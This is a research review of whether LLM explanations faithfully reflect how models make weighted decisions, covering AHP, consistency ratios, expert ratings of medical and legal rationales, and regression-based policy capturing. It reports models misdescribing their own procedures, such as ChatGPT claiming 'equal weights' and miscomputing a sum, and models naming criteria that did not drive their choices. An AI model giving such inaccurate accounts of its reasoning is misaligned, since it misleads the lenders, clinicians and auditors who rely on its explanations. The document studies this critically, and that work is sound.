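When the researchers asked ChatGPT how it had graded the cars, it said that it had applied three of the tables and combined everything above them with "simple equal weights" of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. These weights aren't equal, and the user had agreed to rules rather than weights. ChatGPT also said that it had turned the grades into numbers from 1 to 4 and rounded the average. In another session, it wrote out a weighted sum and gave the total as 3.15, but the figures add up to 3.2.

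In this session, ChatGPT's explanation and the agreed procedure can't both describe how it reached the grades. ChatGPT may have switched to a weighted average, but the only evidence for that is its own explanation, which might be unfaithful too. The two top-ranked cars do get the overall grade that the weighted average predicts. However, both were good or nearly good on all three main branches, so almost any sensible method would have graded them the same.

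Bohanec and colleagues, who are experienced analysts, judged the chatbots informally and didn't repeat the sessions systematically. They used ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3 in mid-2025, and later models may follow a procedure better. They advise letting an LLM propose the criteria and collect facts about the options, and leaving the rules and the evaluation to dedicated software.

### When a program does the sum

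Besides preventing slips in arithmetic, dedicated software can make an explanation faithful by construction, because the same calculation produces both the verdict and the explanation. If a program takes the model's comparisons (2, 3 and 2) and the applicants' ratings, and picks the applicant with the higher total, then the choice is actually based on the weights. "A won by 1.22, mostly because of repayment history" correctly describes how the program got from those inputs to A.

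The guarantee covers only the calculation. It does not explain why the model rated repayment history 2 over income rather than the reverse. The model generated that 2 as text, so all the earlier doubts about rationales apply to it.

Suppose the model has already read both applications and leans towards B for an improper reason, such as her address. It rates low debt 5 over repayment history and 7 over income, and repayment history 2 over income. The weights are then 0.17 for repayment history, 0.09 for income and 0.74 for low debt. The consistency ratio is about 0.01, as before, and B wins by 0.31. The lender gets a correct account of the calculation, but nothing in it shows that the address influenced the result.

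One precaution is to fix the weights before the model sees the options. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this for rubrics, which are checklists for scoring chatbots' answers. An LLM is given the user's question and the checklist, but none of the answers. It compares the checklist items two at a time and picks the more important one, judging each pair in both orders. If the two judgments agree, the chosen item is treated as more important by a fixed ratio. If they disagree, the items count as equal. A program turns the comparisons into weights. A second LLM then marks which items each answer meets, and the answer's score is the total weight of those items.

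Han and colleagues, by contrast, show the model the possible answers before it chooses its criteria, so a leaning towards one answer could affect both the criteria and the weights. A lender could follow Yang and colleagues and set the weights before any applications arrive, much as with a traditional scorecard. But if the model also supplied the ratings, it could still favour B by rating her too highly on every criterion.

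Yang and colleagues tested their weights on six sets of paired answers, each pair with a known better answer. Their method picked the better answer more often than equal weights did on all six sets, but the gains were small. On one set, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, accuracy rose from 72.0% with equal weights to 76.2%. Asking the model to state all the weights at once worked less well, reaching 72.3% on that set and falling slightly below equal weights on two others. The researchers chose some of their method's settings separately for each set, which may have helped it. The results suggest that models give more useful weights when they compare criteria in pairs. They don't show whether a model relies on the same weights when it judges an answer without the checklist.

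When the model writes out the whole procedure as text, even the sum is no longer guaranteed to be calculated as stated. Han and colleagues don't describe any program that does the arithmetic. In their three-turn version, they tell the model to calculate the final scores. In the version with roles set by researchers, the last copy of the model receives the weights and must name the best option and briefly explain why. Its prompt doesn't require a score on each criterion or a total, so it could answer directly from the question without using the weights.

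A lender can partly check a written procedure by redoing the sum. If the model's own figures favour B but it recommends A, the figures didn't determine the choice. If they favour A, the lender still can't tell whether the model chose A because of the sum or would have picked A anyway and generated figures to match.

Whether a program does the arithmetic may also explain why studies disagree about which models benefit from AHP. Han and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite for LLMs choosing the better of two answers to difficult questions. With scores from 1 to 10, the weakest model was right 69.8% of the time when it scored the answers directly and 75.4% with a form of AHP. The strongest was right 87.4% of the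 time with direct scoring, and AHP brought no improvement. In this study, the models supplied the comparisons and formulas did the remaining calculations. A weak model may be able to say which of two criteria matters more but still make mistakes when it has to carry out the whole procedure in text.

He et al. use fuzzy AHP, which expresses each comparison as a range instead of a single number. A 2 might become "between 1 and 3, most likely 2". The model also states its confidence, and higher confidence narrows the range. At a confidence of 0.5, the range from 1 to 3 shrinks to 1.5 to 2.5. The method calculates with these ranges and converts the results into single weights at the end. Fuzzy AHP usually matched or slightly beat ordinary AHP. But the model generates the confidence value too, and the calculation uses it without checking whether it is accurate.

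Even when formulas do all the arithmetic, the criteria and weights explain the procedure's verdict, which may differ from the one the model would have given if asked directly. In one case from He and colleagues, a model's direct scores for two answers were tied while AHP preferred one of them, so the AHP weights can't explain the tie. The researchers also blended the two scores, giving AHP a share of e^(−7 × consistency ratio) and the direct score, which has no weights behind it, the rest. AHP supplies about 93% of the final score at a ratio of 0.01, but only about half at 0.1. The blend was the most accurate option in seven of eight set-ups, but the AHP weights explain only part of its score.

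### What the consistency ratio measures

He and colleagues treat a low consistency ratio as a sign that the structured score is reliable, and Han and colleagues use the ratio to decide which annotations to keep. The ratio detects contradictions in a judge's comparisons. For example, no set of weights can put repayment history above income, income above low debt, and low debt above repayment history.

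Passing the test shows much less, because the ratio measures whether the stated comparisons are coherent with one another, not whether they are faithful. Swapping the names of the criteria in the three loan comparisons gives six possible orders of importance. All six have the same consistency ratio of about 0.01, because the ratio depends only on the numbers. In this case all six also lead to A, by margins from 0.08 to 1.22. A model that assigned the names at random would therefore pass the check and make the same recommendation as one that described its weights correctly.

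A low ratio may not show that the model was coherent. When a model's comparisons fail the check, He and colleagues' software replaces the ones that clash most with the rest. If this doesn't lower the ratio enough, the model has to make new comparisons. Suppose the model rates repayment history 2 over income and income 2 over low debt, but then rates low debt 3 over repayment history. The software could change the last rating to repayment history 4 over low debt, since 2 × 2 = 4, and the ratio would drop to zero. The report to the lender would then contain consistent weights, but also a comparison that the model never made.

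Yang and colleagues let the model revise its comparisons, which seems better. They show the model its earlier judgments and reasons, ask it to compare every pair again, and keep the new table only if its ratio is lower. This improved accuracy on five of the six sets and left it unchanged on the other. But a model can also make its answers more coherent by matching them to its earlier ones, whether or not those were correct.

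The system in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) produces consistent comparisons without asking anyone to compare the criteria. An LLM scores texts such as product reviews on each criterion. Software then measures how differently the scores are distributed in two groups of texts, such as reviews with many helpful votes and reviews with few. It treats a criterion as more important the more it separates the groups, and fills in the AHP table from those measurements. Bang and colleagues note that this makes the comparisons consistent by design, which explains the low consistency ratio. The weights may be useful for predicting votes, but they describe the reviews and the votes rather than anyone's judgment of the criteria.

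## How closely model rationales resemble those of experts

A model can state consistent weights and still give reasons that no expert would accept. Researchers check for this mainly by asking experts to rate the model's rationale, comparing it with reasoning steps that experts wrote out, or classifying its errors. These methods can show whether a rationale is plausible and whether its content is correct, but not whether it is faithful. Most of the evidence comes from medicine.

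### Ratings by experts

In *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), five clinicians rated the reasons LLMs gave for predictions about hospital patients. The models estimated whether a patient had died in hospital, or whether a patient would return within 30 days of going home. The models worked from either tables of physiological measurements or the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. For each of these four tasks, the clinicians rated explanations from the model that had predicted best.

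The clinicians scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on three criteria. Accuracy and safety covers whether the reasoning is clinically sound and matches the patient's record. Completeness covers whether the explanation includes the most important risk factors and connects them logically to the prediction. Utility covers whether it is clear and would help a clinician decide. The table shows the average scores, with the clinicians' agreement in brackets.

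| Task | Accuracy and safety | Completeness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, from measurements | 3.41 (0.79) | 4.14 (0.26) | 4.03 (0.57) |
| Return to hospital, from measurements | 3.60 (0.41) | 4.30 (0.67) | 4.05 (0.35) |
| Death, from discharge summary | 4.30 (0.59) | 4.60 (0.37) | 4.65 (0.43) |
| Return to hospital, from discharge summary | 2.80 (0.72) | 3.93 (0.55) | 3.13 (0.66) |

The measure of agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce:

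kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the last row, completeness scores more than a point higher than accuracy and safety. An explanation can cover the risk factors a clinician would look for and still be wrong about the patient. For instance, it might correctly treat kidney disease as a risk factor for readmission but attribute it to a patient who doesn't have it.

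Explanations of deaths based on discharge summaries scored highest, but that task was unusually easy because doctors write the summaries after the patient has died or left. The researchers removed words such as "expired", but other parts of the text could still reveal the outcome.

Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.26 to 0.79. The lowest figure is for completeness in the first row, so the average of 4.14 may hide disagreement about whether the model had covered what mattered, though kappa can also be low simply because nearly all the scores are similar. Each clinician rated 20 cases from a pool of 100, an average of one rating per case. Kappa can only be calculated from cases that more than one clinician rated, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

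The clinicians also knew each patient's outcome. In 60 of the 100 cases, the model had predicted a death or a return to hospital that never occurred. Clinicians who know that a patient stayed well will probably rate an explanation of why she was in danger more harshly, so the scores may partly measure whether the prediction came true.

In *PROSLEX* (2026), a dataset for predicting which Indian statutes apply to a case, legal experts rated how well each model's explanation fitted the statutes it had predicted. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-4's explanations averaged 3.91 and DeepSeek's 3.83. An explanation can fit the wrong statute well, so a high score doesn't mean that a lawyer would have reached the same conclusion.

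Lawyers were much less impressed when they marked whole exam answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, the examining committee for Poland's procurement appeals body assessed several models' attempts at its qualifying exam. Factual correctness averaged 72%, but the legal reasoning was less than 40% accurate. The committee noted that the most advanced models' drafts could look professional to non-experts, which is a good reason to use qualified raters.

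### Comparison with an expert's steps

A rater who has only the model's text may not notice what is missing from it. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by having physicians write, in advance, the steps needed to answer 500 difficult questions from ten existing medical datasets. Two physicians worked on each question, and a third settled any disagreements.

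An LLM then acts as the judge. It receives the question, the model's whole rationale and one of the doctors' steps, and decides whether the rationale supports that step. It repeats this for every step, and the score is a simple fraction:

score = number of expert steps that the rationale supports / total number of expert steps

In the loan example, a loan officer might write four steps: A has always paid on time, A's income covers the instalments, A's debts are moderate, and A is therefore a better risk than B. A rationale that includes every step except the one about debts scores 0.75. It still scores 0.75 if it also falsely claims that B once went bankrupt. Because the method deducts points for omissions but not for false claims, explanations like those in the last row of the ClinicRealm table could score quite well.

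A model that reaches the right answer by a different but valid route can also lose marks. The reference steps are doctors' accounts of their own reasoning, which may not match how they actually decide.

To validate the method, Zhou and colleagues had medical experts score the rationales of twelve models. They calculated the correlation between the experts' scores and the judge's, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on which model wrote the rationales. When the judge was given the right answer but not the doctors' steps, the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.27.

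Without the steps, the judge also scored far too generously, giving every model an average between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. This is strong evidence against asking an LLM whether a medical rationale is good and treating its answer as an expert opinion. With the steps, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the rationales in about 52 minutes, compared with roughly 62 hours for the experts. Some smaller judges were too lenient even with the steps.

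The paper describes the experts' scoring in two ways, which makes the agreement harder to interpret. In one passage, the experts decide for themselves how many steps a question needs and count how many the rationale contains. In another, they check for the steps the physicians had already written. If the second description is right, the correlation shows that an LLM can recognise a given step about as well as a doctor can, but not that other doctors would have asked for the same steps.

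Models with higher reasoning scores did not always answer more questions correctly. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, had the highest expert score for reasoning, 0.76, but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had a lower reasoning score but the best accuracy, 69%. Zhou and colleagues found wrong answers with partly valid reasoning and right answers with flawed reasoning. The scoring formula may also have contributed to the mismatch, since a rationale that includes most of the relevant considerations can score well even if their weighting is poor. o3 may also have been at a disadvantage because OpenAI hides its reasoning trace, so the experts could score only the explanation it displayed.

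Software can also compare two rationales without an LLM judge by measuring how similar their wording or meaning is. This is quick, but Zhou and colleagues found correlations of only −0.17 to 0.45 between five such measures and the experts' scores. The same weakness may affect a study of exam marking that uses a similar measure.

Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, had seven LLMs mark emails written in Chinese by 30 American college students. One of two certified examiners supplied the models with marked examples. The researchers measured agreement on the marks, which ran from 0 to 6, using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes a two-point difference four times as much as a one-point difference. The two examiners' agreement with each other was 0.87. GPT-4o's agreement was 0.86 with the first examiner and 0.90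 with the second, so it agreed with the examiners about as well as they agreed with each other.

The researchers then converted each rationale into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured how closely the models' vectors aligned with the first examiner's. Identical vectors would score 1. On average, the models' rationales were no more similar to the examiner's when the marks matched than when they differed by one point. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average similarity was 0.57 when the marks matched and 0.62 when they differed by one point. The figures were 0.60 and 0.61 for OpenAI's o1, and 0.46 and 0.54 for GPT-3.5.

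This does not establish that the models marked for different reasons. Two rationales about the same grammar mistakes can have similar vectors even if one treats the mistakes as trivial and the other as serious. Before the comparison, the researchers also deleted common words using a standard list that includes "not", which can make "did not complete the task" identical to "did complete the task". They had no rationales from the second examiner, so they could not measure how similar two human rationales would have been.

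### Classifying the errors

Researchers sort the errors into types because a score of 0.75 doesn't show a developer what went wrong. For ClinicRealm, two clinicians read a sample of explanations and drew up a list of error types. The main ones are facts that don't match the record, missing information, flawed logic, irrelevant information and unwarranted confidence.

The five clinicians who rated the explanations found facts that didn't match the record in 17 of the 60 explanations for false alarms. In the explanations for the 39 correct predictions, they found no such errors, but they did find one instance of flawed logic and two of unwarranted confidence. The correct predictions may have had better explanations, but the clinicians knew which predictions were wrong and may have checked those explanations more closely. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that when models miss a patient at risk,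 the cause is typically flawed logic, but their sample contained only one such patient.

*Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) examined DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model answered 93 correctly, and one of the researchers, a practising clinician, reviewed the seven errors. In one, the patient had a blocked artery in the leg. R1 identified the problem and the need for urgent treatment, but it chose surgery without first giving heparin, a drug that stops clots from growing. Most of the trace was sound, and a doctor reading it could find the missing step.

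In another trace, about a vomiting three-week-old baby, the reasoning led to the correct diagnosis, abnormal development of the pancreas, but R1's final answer was a bowel blockage. This is the only finding in the study that bears directly on faithfulness, because the answer contradicts the conclusion of the reasoning meant to support it. Moëll and colleagues recommend that clinicians see both the trace and the answer to catch such contradictions. But even when the two agree, the answer may have been based on something other than the reasoning in the trace.

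The same case shows that error labels can be unstable. Moëll and colleagues also classify it as anchoring bias, a fixation on the first diagnosis considered. That label is hard to reconcile with a trace that ended on a different, correct diagnosis. In another case, they credit R1 with recognising that a patient's flushing was a side effect of the drug niacin and with ruling out rare tumours, but later fault it for attributing the flushing to rare tumours.

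A second, independent classification might have exposed these problems. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), a study of LLMs on Vietnamese law, two law students independently classified the errors in each of 480 outputs, using nine categories. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.72, and they resolved the remaining differences in a group discussion. Judging every step separately is another safeguard. For *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025), evaluators judged about 537 steps in 120 answers on civil procedure, including each final conclusion, so they could distinguish errors in intermediate steps from errors in the conclusion.

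Even a reliable list of errors doesn't show how closely a model resembles an expert. Moëll and colleagues describe R1's reasoning as sound in the cases it answered correctly, but their procedure called for clinical review only of the errors, and they present only a few correct cases. No doctors answered the same questions, so there is no human error rate to compare with R1's. Terms such as "anchoring bias" also come from research on people, and the researchers acknowledge that they inferred R1's biases from its text. The text can show that R1 kept returning to one diagnosis, but not that this produced its answer.

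They also found that traces averaged 8,118 characters for wrong answers and 3,648 for right ones, and suggest that users treat traces under about 5,000 characters as more reliable. A long trace could be a practical warning sign, but the average for wrong answers is based on only seven cases, and the researchers didn't test the cut-off on new questions. Harder questions could lead to both longer traces and more mistakes.

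### Using an explanation to check the advice

A rationale might help an expert even if it differs from what she would have written. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

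Spitzer and colleagues used three short prompts to have GPT-4 diagnose the patient. When asked only for a diagnosis, it gave one with few or no reasons. When asked to list and explain diagnoses, it gave five in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. When asked to diagnose and explain step by step, it gave one diagnosis with detailed reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in its responses.

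The table compares the three kinds of advice. Where it gives a range, the two figures are for cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it was not. For the list, "GPT-4 correct" and the last two columns refer to the first diagnosis.

| Advice | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
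| One diagnosis, few or no reasons | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning helped because it made radiologists better at judging whether GPT-4 was right. The comparison with the list supports this, since radiologists who received the list usually adopted its first diagnosis even in the seven cases where it was wrong. In three of those cases, the right diagnosis was further down. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for alternatives.

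The comparison with a single diagnosis is weaker support for the explanation. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with detailed reasoning as with hardly any. The step-by-step group was 7.2 points more accurate, but it also received 16 correct diagnoses out of 20 instead of 15. If radiologists follow a correct diagnosis about 90% of the time, one more correct diagnosis could raise accuracy by as much as 4.5 points.

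To try to separate the two effects, the researchers looked at only those patients for whom GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists were correct 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, so step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. It did have an advantage in a separate analysis of all the patients, which adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The evidence that the reasoning itself helped is therefore encouraging but mixed, and it rests on just four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step format.

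It is also uncertain how closely the radiologists examined the reasoning. When the step-by-step diagnosis was correct, they followed it slightly more often if the explanation contained errors (94.0%) than if it didn't (90.8%). They may have recognised the right diagnosis and ignored the faulty argument. They also rated all three kinds of advice as about equally helpful, so their ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

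Less specialised readers may be easier to mislead. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* describes a South Korean study in which radiologists without the relevant subspecialty training tended to accept wrong diagnoses that came with well-written explanations, while specialists resisted them. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the effects of explanations in skin diagnosis depended on the user's expertise. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, specialists diagnosed patients in their own field better with step-by-step reasoning than with no advice.

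One of the 20 patients, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years, had a mass behind that eye and tumours in her liver. GPT-4's step-by-step answer correctly identified melanoma that had started in the eye and spread. Its reasons included the long-standing blindness, the mass and the pattern of spread. A radiologist could check these against the description and scans, and could also spot a mistake. One step has the heading "Pathological Confirmation", but the description mentions only that surgeons removed the eye to obtain tissue, and gives no result. Neither check requires knowing whether the blindness affected GPT-4's answer.

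## Inferring the basis of a judgment from many decisions

To find out what GPT-4 based its diagnosis on, a radiologist would need to see how it decides other cases. Policy capturing is a systematic way to do this without requiring the judge to explain anything. A researcher assembles many cases in which the criteria vary, has the judge decide each one, and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the decisions.

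The approach draws on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which describes how people judge something they can't observe directly. A loan officer can't see whether an applicant will repay, so she judges from the applicant's repayment history, income and debt, which act as the lens. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, write the judgment as a weighted sum of such criteria.

Fitting that sum to the officer's decisions gives the weights she uses. Fitting it to records of who repaid gives the weights that best predict repayment, and comparing the two sets of weights shows which criteria she overrates. Psychologists developed the method to study people, but it needs only cases and decisions, so it works on language models too.

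### From choices to weights

A choice between two applicants has only two outcomes, so researchers usually fit a logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability. As before, call the weights *r* for repayment history, *i* for income and *d* for low debt, and write Δ for A's rating minus B's. The probability *p* that the model picks A is then:

*L* = *b* + *r* · Δ(repayment history) + *i* · Δ(income) + *d* · Δ(low debt)

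*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*))

The constant *b* accounts for any general tendency to pick the applicant labelled A. The software looks for the weights that make the model's actual choices most probable. For example, if the model saw one pair three times and picked A each time, weights that give A a probability of 0.75 would give those three choices a probability of 0.75³, or about 0.42. The software multiplies these probabilities across all the pairs and keeps the weights with the largest product.

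Suppose several hundred choices yield fitted weights of 0.4, 1.2 and 0.9, and *b* is zero. The original pair of applicants then looks like this:

| Criterion | Fitted weight | A's rating minus B's | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Income | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Low debt | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Total | | | 1.1 |

A total of 1.1 gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)), or 0.75. Income contributed most to this total, but the model named repayment history. Repayment history also has the smallest of the three weights, so the model's statement is wrong under either meaning of "mattered most".

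These weights don't add up to 1, and their overall size matters. Doubling all three would keep their proportions the same but raise A's probability to 0.90. Large weights therefore mean that the judge's choices follow the criteria closely, and small ones mean that the judge is erratic or responds to something else.

### How often the named criterion is the driver

Freedman and Toni made this comparison thousands of times. Their models chose between drugs, between public policies and between software products. Each subject had four criteria, and every option was rated low, medium or high on all four. The prompt gave a broad aim, such as the best five-year outcome for patients. Each option was ahead on at least one criterion, so every problem involved a trade-off.

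For each subject, the researchers used 400 problems to fit the weights and another 100 to test them. Every problem came in four versions that differed in the order of the two options and of the criteria, and the model answered each version three times. That gave 4,800 choices for fitting and 1,200 for testing for each subject and model setting. The eight settings came from running each of four models with little or no reasoning before its answer and again with more.

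The regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on the test problems, but the criterion a model named was the driver only 61.0% of the time. The table gives percentages averaged over the three subjects.

| Model | Choices predicted, less reasoning | Choices predicted, more reasoning | Named criterion was the driver, less reasoning | Named criterion was the driver, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
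| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 85.5 | 69.5 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6 | 80.2 | 47.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4 | 81.5 | 60.3 | 69.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1 | 65.3 | 56.3 | 43.6 |

The weights carry information about the models' priorities. Equal weights would have predicted only 69.2% of the choices, and counting the criteria on which each option was ahead would have predicted 63.4%.

The figure of 61.0% is harder to interpret, because even a perfectly accurate model would score only about 80%. Freedman and Toni define the driver by the option that the regression predicts, so if the model picks the other option, a criterion that favours its choice can't match the driver. Guessing among the criteria that favour the chosen option also does better than one in four, because there are often only one or two of them. If the researchers drew the ratings evenly, such guesses would match roughly half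 the time.

By this standard, GPT-5-mini with more reasoning identified the factors behind its choices nearly as well as the measure allows, while GPT-5-nano with less reasoning did no better than guessing. Three of the four models gave better reports with more reasoning. Ministral was the exception, but its two settings used different versions of the model, and the reasoning version's choices were also much harder to predict.

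Freedman and Toni also asked the model, in a fresh conversation, to score from 0 to 1 how decisive each criterion was for the same pair. The highest-scoring criterion was the driver 61.3% of the time, so the mismatch doesn't occur only when the model must name a single criterion. It also persisted in a task with six criteria, about plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks. In that task, the regression predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's, while the criterion the model named was the driver in 64.4% and 56.0% of cases, respectively.

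As a control, the researchers replaced the durability of a drug's effect with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of the border on its label. The models named the irrelevant criterion in at most 0.3% of answers, and the regression identified it as the driver in at most 1.6%. This supports the regression, which found almost no influence where there should have been none. It is weaker evidence that the models' reports are accurate, because a model that only produced plausible reasons wouldn't mention label borders either.

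The occlusion check tested the fitted weights more directly. In three combinations of model and subject, Freedman and Toni hid one criterion, or set it to medium for both options, and had the model choose again. In the 314 cases where the named criterion and the driver differed, hiding the driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named criterion. Setting the ratings to medium changed the choice 59.6% of the time for the driver and 30.6% for the named criterion.

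Some of those changes would have happened anyway. In the main experiment, two answers to versions of the same problem agreed on the choice only 73.3% of the time. But that instability should affect both criteria about equally, so it can't easily explain the gap between them. So when the model's statement and the regression disagree, the regression better predicts what will change the choice.

### Comparing a model's weights with an institution's

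Fitted weights also make it possible to compare two judges. Weller and Barkett fitted the same kind of regression to an institution's past decisions and to LLMs' decisions on the same cases. They measured how similar the two sets of weights, *u* and *v*, were by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + …) / (length of *u* × length of *v*)

The length of a set of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. The similarity is 1 if the two sets of weights have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Two sets can differ in an important way and still have a fairly high similarity. For example, if a bank's weights were 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and the model's were 0.4, 1.2 and 0.9, the similarity would be 0.73, although repayment history has the largest weight for the bank and the smallest for the model.

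In the first of two studies, ten models decided 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. The models received a profile of each case based on 45 yes-or-no features, covering matters such as delay and access to counsel. The similarity between the weights a model gave these features and the court's weights ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Models with more similar weights tended to match more of the court's rulings.

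GPT-5.4-mini had also coded the cases, recording which of the 45 features were present in each. It may have had an advantage in deciding cases described in its own terms, though Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 scored almost as high. A larger concern is that all the weights, including the court's, were estimated from GPT-5.4-mini's coding. If it missed something that swayed the judges, the regression could not have detected it.

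The court's own weights also describe the court only roughly. Given one case with a violation and one without, the court's regression ranks them correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A similarity of 0.84 therefore means that a model resembles the court in the part of the court's behaviour that a weighted sum of 45 features can capture.

The weight a model gives each feature can also change with the prompt. When Weller and Barkett told the models which features were strong, moderate or weak indicators in the court's past decisions, GPT-5.4-nano's similarity rose from −0.21 to about 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from −0.06 to about 0.63.

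The second study used the German Credit dataset, 1,000 historical consumer loans labelled as good or bad risks. The similarity between the five models' weights and those fitted to the dataset was close to zero or negative, from −0.25 to 0.06. On a balanced set of 600 cases, the models matched the labels 44% to 54% of the time, which is about chance. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68%, yet their accuracy was similar. Regressions fitted to the models' decisions predicted those decisions very well, so the models were following policies of their own rather than deciding at random.

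Low similarity is not necessarily a fault here, because a model with a similarity of 1 would reproduce a discriminatory past policy. In the weights fitted to the dataset, sex and marital status had about as much influence as housing or length of employment, and being a foreign worker had nearly as much. When the researchers told the models about these historical weights, the models gave more weight to the applicant's checking account and the loan's length and amount. Their reliance on sex and marital status hardly changed, and their reliance on foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models.

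Weller and Barkett suggest that training may have taught the models not to use these attributes, but allow that the models may be bad at adopting a policy from a description. The models did adopt other parts of this policy, which favours the first explanation, though they performed badly on the task overall. Weller and Barkett treat the good and bad labels as a bank's decisions, but the labels may instead record which customers repaid. In that case, the regression describes the borrowers, on the other side of Brunswik's lens, rather than a bank's policy.

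The models' statements didn't always match their fitted weights either. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but its fitted weights gave that attribute a modest share, which shrank further after the researchers described the historical policy. An auditor who read only the labels would have thought the model relied heavily on foreign-worker status.

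### Different ratings or different weights

The loan example takes the applicants' ratings as given. When judges have to work out the ratings from a document, they can disagree because they read it differently or because they weigh the same reading differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They had 21 LLMs compare pairs of chatbot answers, about 50,000 in all, both overall and on 87 criteria such as clarity and level of detail. They then fitted each LLM's overall choices to its ratings on the criteria.

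When two models chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. For example, 19 models split 8 to 11 over which of two answers about home workouts was better. All 19 judged the same answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight judged the other answer more insightful.

The models' weights, however, differed considerably. The correlation between two models' weights averaged 0.61, whereas weights fitted to separate halves of a single model's choices correlated at 0.91 or more. The differences were about as large when Cao and colleagues gave all the models the same ratings, so they don't come only from differences in the models' own ratings. A lender who switches models may therefore get different decisions even if both models describe every applicant the same way.

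The 85.9% agreement on ratings excludes two models that strongly favoured one position, and every rating that changed when the two answers swapped places. Agreement was much lower on some heavily weighted criteria. When models disagreed about the winner, they agreed only 64.2% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate and 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer, so many disputes probably do start with the facts.

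Cao and colleagues also used the weights to adapt the models. When they kept each model's ratings but fitted new weights to reference labels, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Listing six important criteria in the prompt had less predictable effects. It made Qwen3.5-4B more accurate but moved its fitted weights further from the ones that best matched the labels. A model can therefore give better answers without weighting the criteria as intended.

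### Whether models can describe the trade-offs they make

A researcher can ask a model how much weight it gives each criterion, rather than only which criterion matters most. A judge's self-insight is how closely its stated weights match the weights fitted to its decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to self-insight in medicine. The models could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision, and they separately estimated the probability *p* that the patient was ill.

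Each option has an expected cost. Set the cost of a false alarm at 1, and call the cost of a missed illness *m* and the cost of deferring *h*:

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Diagnose the illness | 1 − *p* |
| Rule it out | *p* × *m* |
| Defer | *h* |

Suppose a model puts the probability of an illness at 0.2 and still diagnoses it. The diagnosis has an expected cost of 0.8, and ruling the illness out would have an expected cost of 0.2 × *m*. If the model is minimising expected cost, *m* must be more than 4, so it treats a missed illness as more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues estimated *m* and *h* from many such choices about heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They also asked the models to state these costs, both for the task in general and for particular patients. The table shows the percentage of a model's actual decisions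 that each set of costs reproduces.

| Model | Costs stated for the task | Costs stated for particular patients | Costs fitted to the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 28.0 | 82.2 |
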